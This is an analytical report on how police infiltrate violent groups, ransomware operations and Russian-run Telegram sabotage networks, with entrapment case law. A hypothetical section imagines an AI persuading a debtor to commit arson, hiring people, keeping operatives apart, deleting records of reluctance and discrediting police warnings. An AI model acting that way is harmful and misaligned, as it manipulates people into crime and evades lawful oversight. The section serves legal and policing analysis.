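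Of the three, only Payne worked for the authorities, so the penetration rate was one in 50, or 2%. The Base's cells had considerable autonomy, and according to an FBI affidavit quoted by Good Morning America, the group avoided central coordination of crimes so that other members could plausibly deny involvement. But the members shared an encrypted messaging service, and the FBI gained access to it when the group admitted Payne. The IRA's cells had a similar weakness, since they all relied on the same internal security unit.

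In November 2019 the FBI charged a member, Richard Tobin, with organising the vandalism of synagogues in Michigan and Wisconsin. Seven more arrests followed in January 2020. Three of those arrested were men in Georgia who had planned to murder a couple they believed were leading anti-fascists, and had included Payne in the plan. Police and FBI agents arrested another three in Maryland and Delaware, including Patrik Mathews, the soldier from Winnipeg, who had discussed violence at a gun-rights rally in Virginia. The seventh man had vandalised one of the synagogues. Courts later convicted the Georgia men, and in 2021 a federal judge sentenced Mathews and one of his associates to nine years each for weapons and immigration offences.

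VICE's *Neo-Nazi Group The Base Is Recruiting Again, Despite FBI Takedown* puts the group's membership at about 60 at its height and about a dozen two years after the arrests, when it had a reputation as a police trap. Such a reputation deters genuine applicants but not undercover officers. If 2 of every 100 applicants are undercover officers and the reputation then deters 80% of the genuine applicants, the officers' share rises from 2% to about 9% without the police sending anyone new.

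### The plot against Gretchen Whitmer

The best-placed informant in the Michigan case, Dan Chappel, joined the Wolverine Watchmen militia as a genuine member. According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *United States v. Fox* (2025), he became alarmed in March 2020 because the members' talk had moved from firearms practice to killing police officers. He went to the FBI and agreed to stay in the group as an informant.

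The plot's two leaders came from outside the militia. Barry Croft, of Delaware, had talked since late 2019 about seizing a state governor. He befriended Adam Fox, of Grand Rapids, on Facebook and put him in touch with the Watchmen. Croft and Fox were angry about the COVID-19 restrictions that Whitmer, Michigan's governor, had imposed. Over the summer of 2020 they decided to kidnap her from her holiday home before the November election.

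Both men worried about infiltration. In 2019 Croft had talked of calling a gathering in Ohio at such short notice that federal agents would not have time to get someone in. When militia groups met in Ohio in June 2020, the people invited included Steve Robeson, an FBI informant who carried a recording device. Two weeks later Fox held a planning meeting in the basement of the shop where he lived. He collected everyone's phones at the trapdoor, but Chappel still recorded the meeting. Fox had also invited Mark Schweers, an undercover FBI agent he had met two days before.

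The FBI then had Chappel, its plant in the group, introduce an undercover agent, Timothy Bates, as an old Army friend who could get explosives. On the night of 12 September the group drove to the area around Whitmer's house in three vehicles. The court lists ten people on the drive, three of whom worked for the FBI. All three rode in the first car with the group's two leaders, Fox and Croft.

The wider investigation used more informants than this, at least twelve according to Ken Bensinger and Jessica Garrison's 2021 report in BuzzFeed News. Most only passed on what they heard, but Robeson helped bring militia members together, and prosecutors later accused him of also working against the government. The government's own lawyers, Sauer, Galeotti and Rao, wrote in their *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) that "significant numbers" of informants and undercover agents had taken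 part in developing the scheme.

The two sides disagreed about whether there would have been a plot without the FBI's involvement. Fox asked an acquaintance who knew about explosives to help, but the man refused. Bates then agreed to supply explosives for $4,000. Agents arrested Fox on 7 October as he was going to make a down payment. He had $276 on him and another $600 at home, so he may have lacked both the contacts and the money to do what he talked about. But Fox had proposed the kidnapping himself, and Croft had set off a home-made bomb at the group's training camp in September without any help from Bates.

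### Five acquittals and three reversals

Authorities charged 14 men, six in federal court and eight in state courts. Four pleaded guilty and ten went to trial, where juries convicted five and acquitted five. At the first federal trial, in spring 2022, the jury acquitted two men and deadlocked on Fox and Croft. A second jury convicted both that August, and the judge sentenced Fox to 16 years and Croft to 19 years and 7 months. Another jury convicted three members of the Watchmen, Joseph Morrison, Pete Musico and Paul Bellar, of providing material support for terrorism. In 2023 a state jury acquitted the remaining three defendants, including the brothers William and Michael Null.

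Michigan's Court of Appeals reversed Morrison's convictions in June 2026 and those of Musico and Bellar in July. The judges held that kidnapping is not a violent felony under the state's terrorism law, because a person can commit it without force. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Musico* (2026), the error was in the jury instructions, so the state may try the men again. Attorney General Dana Nessel has begun an appeal in Morrison's case and promised to appeal the other two reversals, according to her office's *AG Nessel Vows to Appeal Reversal of Wolverine Watchmen Convictions* (2026). After the July reversals, only two of the ten men who had stood trial still had convictions.

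Those reversals had nothing to do with informants. The use of informants may have contributed to the acquittals, because the defence had argued that the FBI created the plot. But juries do not give reasons, and the jurors may have doubted that some of the men ever agreed to it. Judges have been less receptive to complaints about the FBI. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions of Fox and Croft, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Croft's appeal in January 2026. That November, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which the Null brothers accused the government of conspiring to frame them, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Judge dings lawsuit by brothers cleared in Gretchen Whitmer kidnap case*.

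### Inducement and predisposition

Entrapment is a defence in American federal law for a person whom the government persuaded to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. The Supreme Court first accepted it in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). A Prohibition agent posing as a tourist visited a North Carolina man named Sorrells, found that they had served in the same army division, and repeatedly asked him for whisky. Sorrells refused at first, then went and got some. The Court ruled that a jury should have been allowed to consider whether the agent had entrapped him.

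*Sherman v. United States* (1958) shows the kind of pressure that can count toward entrapment. An informant met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informant said he was suffering and repeatedly asked for drugs until Sherman obtained some. Sherman had old drug convictions, but the Court did not think they showed he was ready to sell when the informant approached him. It distinguished trapping an unwary innocent from trapping an unwary criminal.

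In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Court added that prosecutors must prove the defendant was disposed to break the law before the government first approached him. Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought magazines with pictures of naked boys while they were still legal. After Congress banned such material, two government agencies wrote to him for 26 months in the names of invented organisations and a pen pal, and he eventually ordered an illegal magazine. The Court threw out his conviction by five votes to four, because prosecutors had shown only a disposition that the government's letters might have produced.

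An entrapment defense therefore requires both inducement and a lack of predisposition. Inducement means an opportunity plus something more, such as threats, persistent requests or an appeal to friendship. Providing the means or making the crime easier is not enough. In assessing predisposition, the Sixth Circuit gives most weight to whether the defendant was reluctant and gave in only after repeated persuasion.

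Croft failed this test because he had posted about hanging governors and talked about kidnapping one before he met any informant. The court also found no moment at which he hesitated. It accepted that the trial judge had excluded too many of the informants' recorded statements, which the defence wanted the jury to hear. But many of these statements never reached Croft, so they could not have induced him, and the court thought the rest would not have changed the verdict.

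Some states' entrapment tests focus more on police conduct than on the defendant. The Michigan Supreme Court explained in *People v. Jade* (Hood, 2026) that a Michigan judge must dismiss the charge if police tactics could have led a hypothetical law-abiding person in the defendant's circumstances to commit the crime, or if the police behaved too badly for a court to tolerate. Jade had answered a police advertisement for an adult escort, and the decoy then told him she was 15. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly considered whether the police had moved Jade from a lesser offence to a more serious one.

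### Looseley and abuse of process

In England entrapment is not a defence, but a judge can stop a prosecution as an abuse of the court's process if the police have behaved badly enough. The House of Lords set out the approach in *R v Looseley* (2001), which it decided together with a second case. Looseley had readily supplied heroin to an undercover officer who telephoned and asked for it, and the Lords let his conviction stand. In the second case, officers offered a man cheap cigarettes over several weeks while pressing him to find them heroin, although he told them he did not deal in it. The Lords agreed that the judge had been right to stop that prosecution.

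Judges mainly ask whether the officers did no more than offer an opportunity that other people might also have offered. They also consider whether the police had reasonable grounds for suspicion and whether senior officers authorised and supervised the operation. A defendant's criminal record or willingness to commit the crime matters much less than in American federal courts, because it does not excuse police misconduct. Under this approach, the FBI could easily have justified infiltrating the Watchmen, because Chappel had reported talk of murder. A judge would probably have examined the offer of explosives more closely.

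### Whether stings create terrorists

Informants or undercover officers appeared in around half or more of the American Islamic State prosecutions, and critics had objected to such cases for years. Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk made the most systematic attempt to test their complaint in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015). They collected more than 500 American terrorism prosecutions, roughly 300 of which involved an informant or undercover officer, and coded them for 20 indicators of possible entrapment. These included who had proposed the crime, whether the government's side had applied pressure or offered rewards, and whether the defendant had shown any earlier interest in terrorism. The indicators were common, and the most serious plots tended to have the most.

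This is good evidence that the FBI often played a large part in plots, but weaker evidence that the defendants would otherwise have stayed harmless. Some of the indicators are likely to appear in almost any long sting. The FBI may also get more involved when it thinks somebody might bomb a building, which would give serious cases high scores even if the suspects were dangerous from the start. The indicators also do not amount to a legal finding of entrapment. Up to the time of the study, no entrapment defense had won an acquittal in a post-9/11 terrorism trial, though critics argued that the predisposition test made this almost impossible for anyone who had said something violent.

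Human Rights Watch made the critics' case in *Illusion of Justice*, a 2014 report written with Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. The report examined 27 federal terrorism cases and argued that the FBI had sometimes turned law-abiding people into terrorists by suggesting the crime or urging them on. Several targets were poor or had mental disabilities. Because the cases were not a random sample, they can't establish how often FBI investigations worked this way.

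The Newburgh Four are the best-known example. In 2008 an FBI informant posing as a rich Pakistani businessman met James Cromitie, a Walmart worker who lived near Newburgh, New York. The informant offered him as much as $250,000 to join an attack. Cromitie avoided him for weeks, then lost his job and got back in touch. He brought in three other men for money, and in May 2009 police arrested all four after they had planted fake bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx. The FBI had supplied the bombs and a fake missile meant for use against military aircraft.

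Judge Colleen McMahon gave each man 25 years, the minimum the law allowed, but said that "only the government could have made a terrorist out of Mr. Cromitie". An appeals court still upheld the convictions, relying partly on violent remarks Cromitie had made soon after meeting the informant. McMahon ordered the early release of his three co-defendants in 2023 and of Cromitie in 2024.

Defenders of stings reply that a person willing to help with a bombing who meets an FBI agent first might have met a real bomber later. Mohamed Osman Mohamud, a student in Oregon, came close to doing so. Before the FBI contacted him, he had been corresponding with a man who was trying to put him in touch with militants abroad, but he used the wrong email address for their contact and never got through. An undercover agent then wrote to him, pretending to belong to the same circle. In November 2010, Mohamud tried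 to set off what he thought was a bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland.

The reply is much less convincing for Cromitie, who had no such contacts and no obvious way of finding any. This difference matters under *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a person is predisposed only if he is both willing to commit the crime and in a position to do so, such that a real criminal would probably have drawn him in if the government had not. Other courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which heard Mohamud's appeal, have rejected the requirement that he be in such a position.

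### If an AI made the first approach

Courts do not seem to have decided how entrapment applies when an AI recruits someone and an officer joins later, so the answer is an inference from the existing tests. Suppose an AI spends six weeks persuading a man with heavy debts to burn down a warehouse. In the seventh week, an undercover officer whom the AI has hired as a driver meets him to discuss the job. Anyone who thinks the man is a victim will point out that he refused five times before he agreed.

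An American federal court would probably reject his defence. Entrapment concerns persuasion by the government, and the persuasion here came from the AI. The court would assess his disposition before the officer's first contact, and by then the AI had already changed his mind. His case might resemble Jacobson's in every respect except that the AI, rather than the government, sent the messages. For many defendants, entrapment could matter less than the separate question of whether people hired by an AI know enough to be guilty of a crime.

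An English judge would probably reach the same result, because an officer who accepts a role in an existing plan has not created it. In *R v TL* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered a trap set by a private citizen, a member of a vigilante group who had posed online as a 14-year-old girl. The court reversed the trial judge's decision to stop the prosecution, but left open the possibility that private misconduct could be so serious that a court should not rely on its results. An AI's threats against a recruit's family might meet that standard, though the recruit would more naturally plead duress.

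The officer's position changes if he does more than join. If the AI had asked the man only to photograph the warehouse, and the officer suggested burning it, the idea of arson would have come from the government. After *Jade*, Michigan's courts would have to consider this kind of escalation. An officer could also create an entrapment problem indirectly, by telling the AI that the job needs a second person and letting it find and persuade one. Some federal courts allow an entrapment defence when the government's inducement reaches the defendant through a middleman who does not know he is working for the police. It is unsettled whether software could be such a middleman, but it would be hard to justify making the defendant's rights depend on that.

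Widespread AI recruitment would also strengthen the argument that a willing suspect might have met a real accomplice. Someone with a 1% chance each year of meeting one has about a 5% chance over five years. If automated recruiters raised the yearly chance to 20%, the five-year chance would be 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but if real recruiters became much more common, a court applying *Hollingsworth* might find that many more people were in a position to commit serious crimes. Cromitie would have been easier to convict if real recruiters had been messaging thousands of unemployed men.

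An entrapment defence would depend heavily on the messages. Lawyers in the Whitmer case argued over more than 200 recorded statements, and the jury needed to know who had suggested what, and when. A network run by text could in principle leave a complete record of this. But the officer's record would begin only when he joined, and the AI might have deleted or altered earlier messages that showed a recruit's reluctance.

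Even where the law favoured prosecutors, they would have to worry about juries. A careful AI would keep its operatives apart, so a recruit might never meet another genuine recruit. If the only person he had met through the work was an undercover officer, a jury might find it hard to believe that the police had merely joined an existing plot.

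## Police inside ransomware groups: Hive and LockBit

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. In the largest groups, administrators write the software and run the servers, while criminals called affiliates break into victims' networks and install it. The affiliate usually keeps 80% of each ransom. An administrator may have hundreds of affiliates and know them only by their online names. Unlike The Base, a ransomware group never needs to meet anyone, which makes it more similar to an AI recruiter.

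### What affiliates have to prove

The ransomware group KillSec tells applicants that it considers their reputation on hacker forums, their record with other groups and the balance in their cryptocurrency wallets. A trusted partner can also vouch for them. In its rules, copied in RansomLook's *killsec3 — RaaS Rules*, the group calls a deposit of one bitcoin its most effective check and claims that the deposit keeps out police, journalists and competitors. RansomLook's *eraleign (apt73) — RaaS Rules* describes much the same checks of reputation, past work and money by another group.

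The deposit looks like one of the hard-to-fake signs that Hegghammer recommends. KillSec credits it toward later commissions, so a working affiliate gets the money back and an infiltrator who attacks nobody loses it. But a police force can more easily afford to lose one bitcoin than many young hackers can.

Many genuine affiliates lose their entry fee too. The National Crime Agency, the British agency that led the case against LockBit, counted 194 affiliates up to February 2024 in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024). Up to 114 of these (59%) had paid thousands to join and apparently never earned anything. Forty-six, about a quarter of the membership, had never prepared an attack, so a plant who paid the fee and then did nothing would have looked like one of them.

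Tests of skill are also a weak safeguard, because people who know how to break into networks can work for the police. The Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) describes how an FBI informant answered the BlackCat group's advertisement for affiliates on a public forum. A member of the group asked technical questions, liked the answers, and sent the informant a login for the affiliates' control panel. The FBI then got a warrant and used the panel to learn how BlackCat managed its attacks.

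The clearest case of an informant joining a ransomware group as an affiliate is BlackCat, but it is hard to say how much the informant achieved. The FBI later collected the secret keys to 946 of the group's websites, which would let it redirect visitors to its own pages. It also built a decryption tool and offered it to more than 500 victims. The Justice Department credits the tool with saving victims from about $68 million in ransom demands. The FBI's affidavit does not connect either the keys or the tool to the informant's login.

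### Why every affiliate gets a login

An affiliate can't do the job without the control panel. An FBI agent's affidavit, released by the Justice Department (2023), explains how Hive's panel worked. The affiliate used it to create a record for each victim, download a copy of the ransomware, follow the negotiations and click a button to ask for a share of the ransom. All of these entries went into one database, which the administrators also used.

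LockBit gave its affiliates more freedom. Earlier groups had collected the ransoms and paid affiliates afterwards, so affiliates worried about being cheated. According to Analyst1's *Negotiating with LockBit*, LockBit let them handle the money themselves. Sophos' *LockBit in Action* adds that LockBit's administrators did little to supervise affiliates, which helped the group grow but left the administrators unaware of what some affiliates were doing.

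The affiliates had little need to know one another, much like members of different IRA cells, but the database had records of them all. Police who got into it could learn about every affiliate even with a penetration rate of zero, meaning no plants among them. Even the best screening would have made no difference. An AI that recruited by private message would not need a panel, but its hiring and payment records would be just as revealing.

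### Seven months inside Hive

Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims from June 2021 and took over $100 million in ransoms in its first year. In late July 2022, FBI agents from the Tampa office gained secret access to Hive's control panel. Bryan Smith, an FBI section chief, says in The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023) that the team "essentially operated like an affiliate", but he was describing what the agents did once they were in the system. Officials said the agents used search warrants and court orders to get in, and none mentioned applying to join. The FBI therefore seems to have penetrated the recruiter's systems by technical means, without using a false recruit.

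Hive's software made a separate decryption key for each victim. The agents generated these keys themselves, and FBI offices delivered them to victims in the United States and abroad. According to the affidavit, 336 victims got keys over about six months, sometimes within hours of an attack. The FBI also gave keys to about 1,000 organisations that Hive had attacked earlier, some of which could still recover lost data. In a few cases the agents saw an attack coming and warned the target before Hive encrypted anything.

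The FBI estimates that this averted $130 million in ransom payments, or about $390,000 for each of the 336 victims. Three cases that the attorney general described in Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), involving a school district, a hospital and a food company, account for $18 million of it. The total is probably more than the victims would have paid. To collect that much, Hive would have had to take in over twice as much per month as it did in its first year, and from only some of its victims. The figure makes more sense as a sum of ransom demands, which victims often negotiate down or refuse. Smith considers it conservative because it leaves out what victims spend on lawyers and repairs, but those costs are separate from ransom payments.

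The keys also could not stop Hive from publishing stolen data. Hive copied its victims' files before encrypting them and threatened to publish the copies, so a hospital with a working key could still find its patients' records online. Hive also continued to attack new victims every day while the FBI monitored the group.

When the Tampa team got in, it did not know whether the access would last an hour, a day or a week, so it started getting keys to victims immediately. Every key it handed out might have alerted Hive. Smith says the FBI normally asks whether helping a victim will expose an investigation and make it impossible to act against the criminals later. With Hive, it decided that the number of people it could help outweighed this risk.

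Hive apparently never noticed that the FBI was giving keys to its victims. If each of the 336 deliveries had carried even a 1% chance of exposing the FBI, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 3%, so the real risk per delivery was probably much smaller. A failed IRA operation suggested an informer, but a ransomware victim who stops negotiating may just have good backups. The victims also kept quiet about the keys, although only 20% to 25% of them had reported the attack and the FBI had to approach the rest itself.

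On 11 January 2023, investigators copied Hive's servers in Los Angeles, while partners searched two more in the Netherlands. They found messages between members and information on 250 affiliates. Later that month, they seized the servers and put a police notice on Hive's sites. They announced no arrests at the time. By the end of the year, a new group called Hunters International was using Hive's code, which it said it had bought.

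### Operation Cronos

LockBit was a much larger group, responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before its seizure, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. The case had been open at Eurojust, the European Union's judicial agency, since April 2022, and police from ten countries eventually joined (Eurojust, 2024). On 20 February 2024, the National Crime Agency announced that it had infiltrated LockBit's network and taken control of it (*International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*).

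Like the Hive case, this was a technical seizure. The agency did not say in its announcements how it got in. The Stack's *Coalition calls time on LockBit ransomware gang* reported that LockBit's affiliates blamed a known flaw in PHP, a common web programming language, that the administrators had failed to patch. If they were right, the group had neglected its own server even though it checked its recruits. An AI might maintain its servers better, but the police could also use AI to look for flaws in them.

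The police took LockBit's source code, its chats and over 1,000 decryption keys, and by May they had more than 2,500 keys. They shut down 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated further action in which police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) reports that participating agencies also closed 14,000 accounts linked to the group.

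The police also used what they had seized to frighten the affiliates. Anyone who logged in to the panel found a message that greeted them by username and told them that the police now had LockBit's code, its chats, and details of victims and ransoms. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* quotes the message as ending "Have a nice day". The message was harder to dismiss as a bluff than a stranger's claim to have broken into LockBit, because it appeared inside the panel after a successful login.

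LockBit had used a public website to shame victims who refused to pay. The police redesigned it and spent a week publishing facts about LockBit there, including a list of its affiliates. The disclosures gave victims new reasons not to pay, which also hurt affiliates who had done nothing to attract attention. LockBit had promised to delete stolen data after payment but had kept copies. It had also announced it had expelled an affiliate for attacking a children's hospital in December 2022, but the affiliate stayed and prepared 127 more attacks.

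In May 2024 the police used the same site to name LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and joined Britain and Australia in imposing sanctions on him. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* also alleged that after the seizure he had contacted the police and offered his services in exchange for the identities of his competitors. No court has tested this allegation. Affiliates who believed it would have had to wonder what else he might offer the police.

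The police had the history of 194 accounts, but identifying and reaching the affiliates who owned them was slower work. By May 2024 American prosecutors had charged five alleged affiliates, three of them before the seizure, and two of the five were in custody. Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut* reported that police announced four more arrests connected with LockBit that autumn. It also reported that Britain, the United States and Australia imposed further sanctions, including on an affiliate with ties to Evil Corp, another Russian crime group.

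### How much trust LockBit lost

By May 2024 LockBit had 69 active affiliates, down from 194, and its average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The remaining affiliates seemed less skilled, and LockBit was filling a new website with old victims to look busier than it was. The drop in affiliates is probably exaggerated, because the 194 includes everyone who had used the service over about two years, and some may have left before the police arrived.

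Distrust is also hard to separate from the other effects of the seizure, because LockBit lost its servers and its affiliates' confidence in the same week. Its reputation was already suffering because two leading criminal forums had banned its administrator around that time and labelled him a cheat. Analyst1 describes the label as arguably worse for him than the ban, since it warned other criminals not to work with him.

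Still, distrust probably did LockBit lasting damage. Other groups offered affiliates similar software on similar terms, so even a modest fear of LockBit was a good reason to switch. A year after the seizure, Computer Weekly quoted Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Secureworks, as saying that affiliates had scattered to other schemes or started working independently. Their departure hurt LockBit but did not necessarily reduce ransomware attacks overall.

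In March 2024, BlackCat's administrators apparently posted a fake police seizure notice to cover their disappearance with an affiliate's share of a $22 million ransom. After that, affiliates who saw a seizure notice had to consider that their recruiters might have written it.

Police who took over an AI's accounts could send its operatives a similar warning, or they could pose as the AI. A warning might work better on these people than it did on LockBit's affiliates, who already knew they were criminals. Someone who thought he was delivering parcels for an ordinary company would learn that he might be part of a crime, and could go to the police with his messages and payment records. But the AI could write to him from a new account and say the warning was a fraud. If he had only dealt with it by text, he might not know which message to believe.

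LockBit tried to rebuild by lowering its standards. According to the security company Trellix, its new panel let anyone register for $777, whereas affiliates had once paid thousands. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into the panel and published its database, exposing a second set of affiliates' dealings from December 2024 to April 2025. Hackread's *LockBit Leak Shows Affiliates Use Pressure Tactics, Rarely Get Paid* found that the database recorded a commission for affiliates in only 2.8% of cases, though some payments may have gone unrecorded.

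*Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the police operation, but notes that the group remained active throughout 2024. LockBit was promoting a new version of its software, LockBit 5.0, by April 2025 and released it that September. In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) still judged that the group had become less significant since the seizure. These assessments cover at most the first few months of LockBit 5.0, so they can't show whether the new version brought the affiliates back in 2026.

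## Saboteurs hired over Telegram

The closest human precedent for an AI that hires people by message is the Russian intelligence services' hiring of strangers in Europe since 2022. The services find many of these people through the messaging app Telegram, pay them little, and barely vet them. Most of the jobs are simple, such as photographing a railway or setting fire to a warehouse, so the recruits, unlike ransomware affiliates, don't need to know how to break into computer networks.

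### Who hires whom

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64% of Russian-linked incidents in Europe before 2022, but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024.

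*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 low-level agents and found that officers usually worked through handlers and intermediaries rather than contacting agents directly. One intermediary, a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia, recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs*.

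Recruits often don't know who is paying them. A Dutch police official quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya said that an offer may mention only setting fire to something for 5,000 euros. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, describes a case in which a first arson attempt failed, so the handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. The ICCT keeps a database of these attacks with the think tank GLOBSEC.

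About 95% of the 172 perpetrators in that database had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and almost all of them did it for money. Around half travelled to the target country for the job, and most of these travellers got only a few hundred euros. Handlers often began with small tasks and small payments and then increased both. Burkett describes CIA officers using a similar approach that starts with a telephone directory.

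Losing such people does handlers little harm. The handlers are usually in Russia, out of reach, and they can replace a recruit cheaply and withhold most of the payment until they see results. Even a failed job may be useful to them. Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), argues that failed attacks still create fear and take up security services' time.

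### The London warehouse fire

Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from Leicester, joined a Telegram channel called AP Wagner Chat in June 2023. The Wagner Group was a Russian private military company that came under the Russian leadership's direct control that month. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), Earl was soon in touch with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, which offered him money for "missions". Another Telegram channel, with more than 500,000 subscribers, published at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 telling people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

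Earl's first completed mission was to burn a warehouse in east London that handled parcels for Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in Croydon. Reeves recruited Nii Kojo Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah recruited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. On the night of 20 March 2024, Rose splashed petrol around the building and lit it while Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage. Of the five men, only Earl knew that the target had anything to do with Ukraine.

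Nothing in the court's account suggests that Privet Bot checked anyone below Earl. The Russians instead judged the fire itself, which they thought was clumsy, and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency, roughly one three-hundredth of the cost of the damage. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that he got it. Privet Bot told Earl that he would need its approval for the next fire and would have to give the time and place in advance.

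Earl had little idea whom he could trust. Eight days before the fire, one of his online contacts said he was serving in the British armed forces and could supply information. Prosecutors said Earl tried to pay him, according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. The judge described the contact only as someone who said he was a soldier, so he could have been a plant. Another contact, Ashton Evans, offered to arrange a second attack and later told police that he had been stringing Earl along to get a refund on bad cocaine. The jury convicted Evans of failing to report what he knew about terrorism. The judge accepted that Reeves, too, may have discussed further attacks partly to trick Earl into paying him for the first. Earl boasted to the Russians about his contacts and experience, and they kept giving him work even though some of their replies showed that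 they didn't believe him.

Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire. By then he was preparing attacks on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, and discussing kidnapping their owner, a Russian dissident. The judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody and Reeves to 12.

ICCT classes Earl as a believer in the Russian cause who approached Russian intelligence himself. The judge thought his main motive was greed and that his approval of Russia's war may have been role play. The judge could not be sure even with Earl's messages and two years of hindsight, so Privet Bot had little chance of using Earl's opinions to tell whether he was an undercover officer.

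How much an infiltrator could have learned depends on his place in this chain. An undercover officer working as the driver would have known three men and one address, and might have prevented the fire. An officer in Earl's place would have known much more, because the Russians had told Earl about the Mayfair businesses and a warehouse in the Czech Republic that they wanted burned, and had asked him about bank accounts holding money for Ukraine. But ten days after the London fire, somebody set fire to a Spanish warehouse owned by one of the same companies, and the court's account gives no sign that Earl knew beforehand.

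### Recruits in Ukraine and Israel

Russian services also use local recruits in Ukraine, sometimes for deadlier work. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, announced that it had detained two women who were making bombs for crowded places in Kyiv and Zhytomyr on behalf of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. One was a 24-year-old soldier in the Ukrainian army and the other was her friend. Police had arrested three members of the same cell in December 2025, after an attack in Kyiv. If those arrests led to the two women, the FSB lost other members of the cell as well as the people who carried out the attack. The cell also gave the FSB a plotter inside the Ukrainian army, whom it would rarely find by advertising casual labour.

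Iran has recruited Israelis online in much the same way. Since the first major case in September 2024, Israel has arrested dozens of people on suspicion of working for Iranian agents. Crissy (2026) reports in *Iran's Israeli spy network* that the suspects' alleged tasks ranged from photographing officials and military sites to planning attacks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment*, the recruiters rely on "fishing expeditions and luck", then make steadily larger demands. Lior Shalev (2026) reports on the Israeli news site Mako that most cases were still undecided in October 2026, although some defendants had received long prison sentences.

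In December 2026 Israel announced the arrest of six more citizens in their twenties, one of them a soldier. Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reports that five of them allegedly photographed places in Eilat, Ashdod and Netanya for cryptocurrency during October and November. Some had communicated with the Iranians through a Telegram group called "The Agents". A shared group is convenient for a handler, but a single infiltrator or seized phone may expose several recruits.

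Relatives and other citizens also knew about the contact with Iran. Any of them could have informed the authorities, and the Iranians had no chance to screen them. But such people may stay silent. Evans knew part of the London warehouse's postcode three days before the fire and did not tell the authorities, and Reeves boasted to a close friend about having work from Wagner.

Some Iranian handlers ask their recruits to find others. *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran* (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that an Iranian contact asked a man to recruit another soldier. If that man had been working for the Israelis, they could have chosen the second soldier as well.

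### Counting the incidents

Three organisations have published widely used counts of Russian-linked incidents in Europe. The Associated Press counts only incidents that Western officials blame on Russia, its proxies or Belarus. The total in its reports was 59 in March 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution), 145 in December 2025 (Daily Sabah) and more than 150 by May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

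The third count is by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) gives some of the IISS's results for the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14. Those 14 were 16% of all recorded incidents, which implies a total of about 90.

| Count | Period | Total | What it includes |
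|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | February 2022 to May 2026 | more than 150 | Sabotage, arson, vandalism and murder plots, but also cyberattacks, propaganda and spying |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Physical attacks and plots, from vandalism to attempted assassination |
| IISS | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 90 | All Russian-linked operations it recorded, including reconnaissance and intimidation |

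The first two totals count different things and are nearly equal only by coincidence. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) also warns against comparing the new IISS figures with the institute's narrower 2025 study, which found that sabotage had almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

The trend is hard to establish from these totals. The Associated Press recorded 26 arson and explosives plots in 2024 and 6 in 2025, according to its report in Insurance Journal (2025), while the IISS found that the use of arson and explosives increased in the year to September 2026. Late discovery of incidents may explain part of the fall in 2025. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added to its database in February 2026, 29 were older ones that had only just come to light, including 20 from 2024. Many suspicious events are never included in such counts. Germany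 recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but seldom identified the perpetrators.

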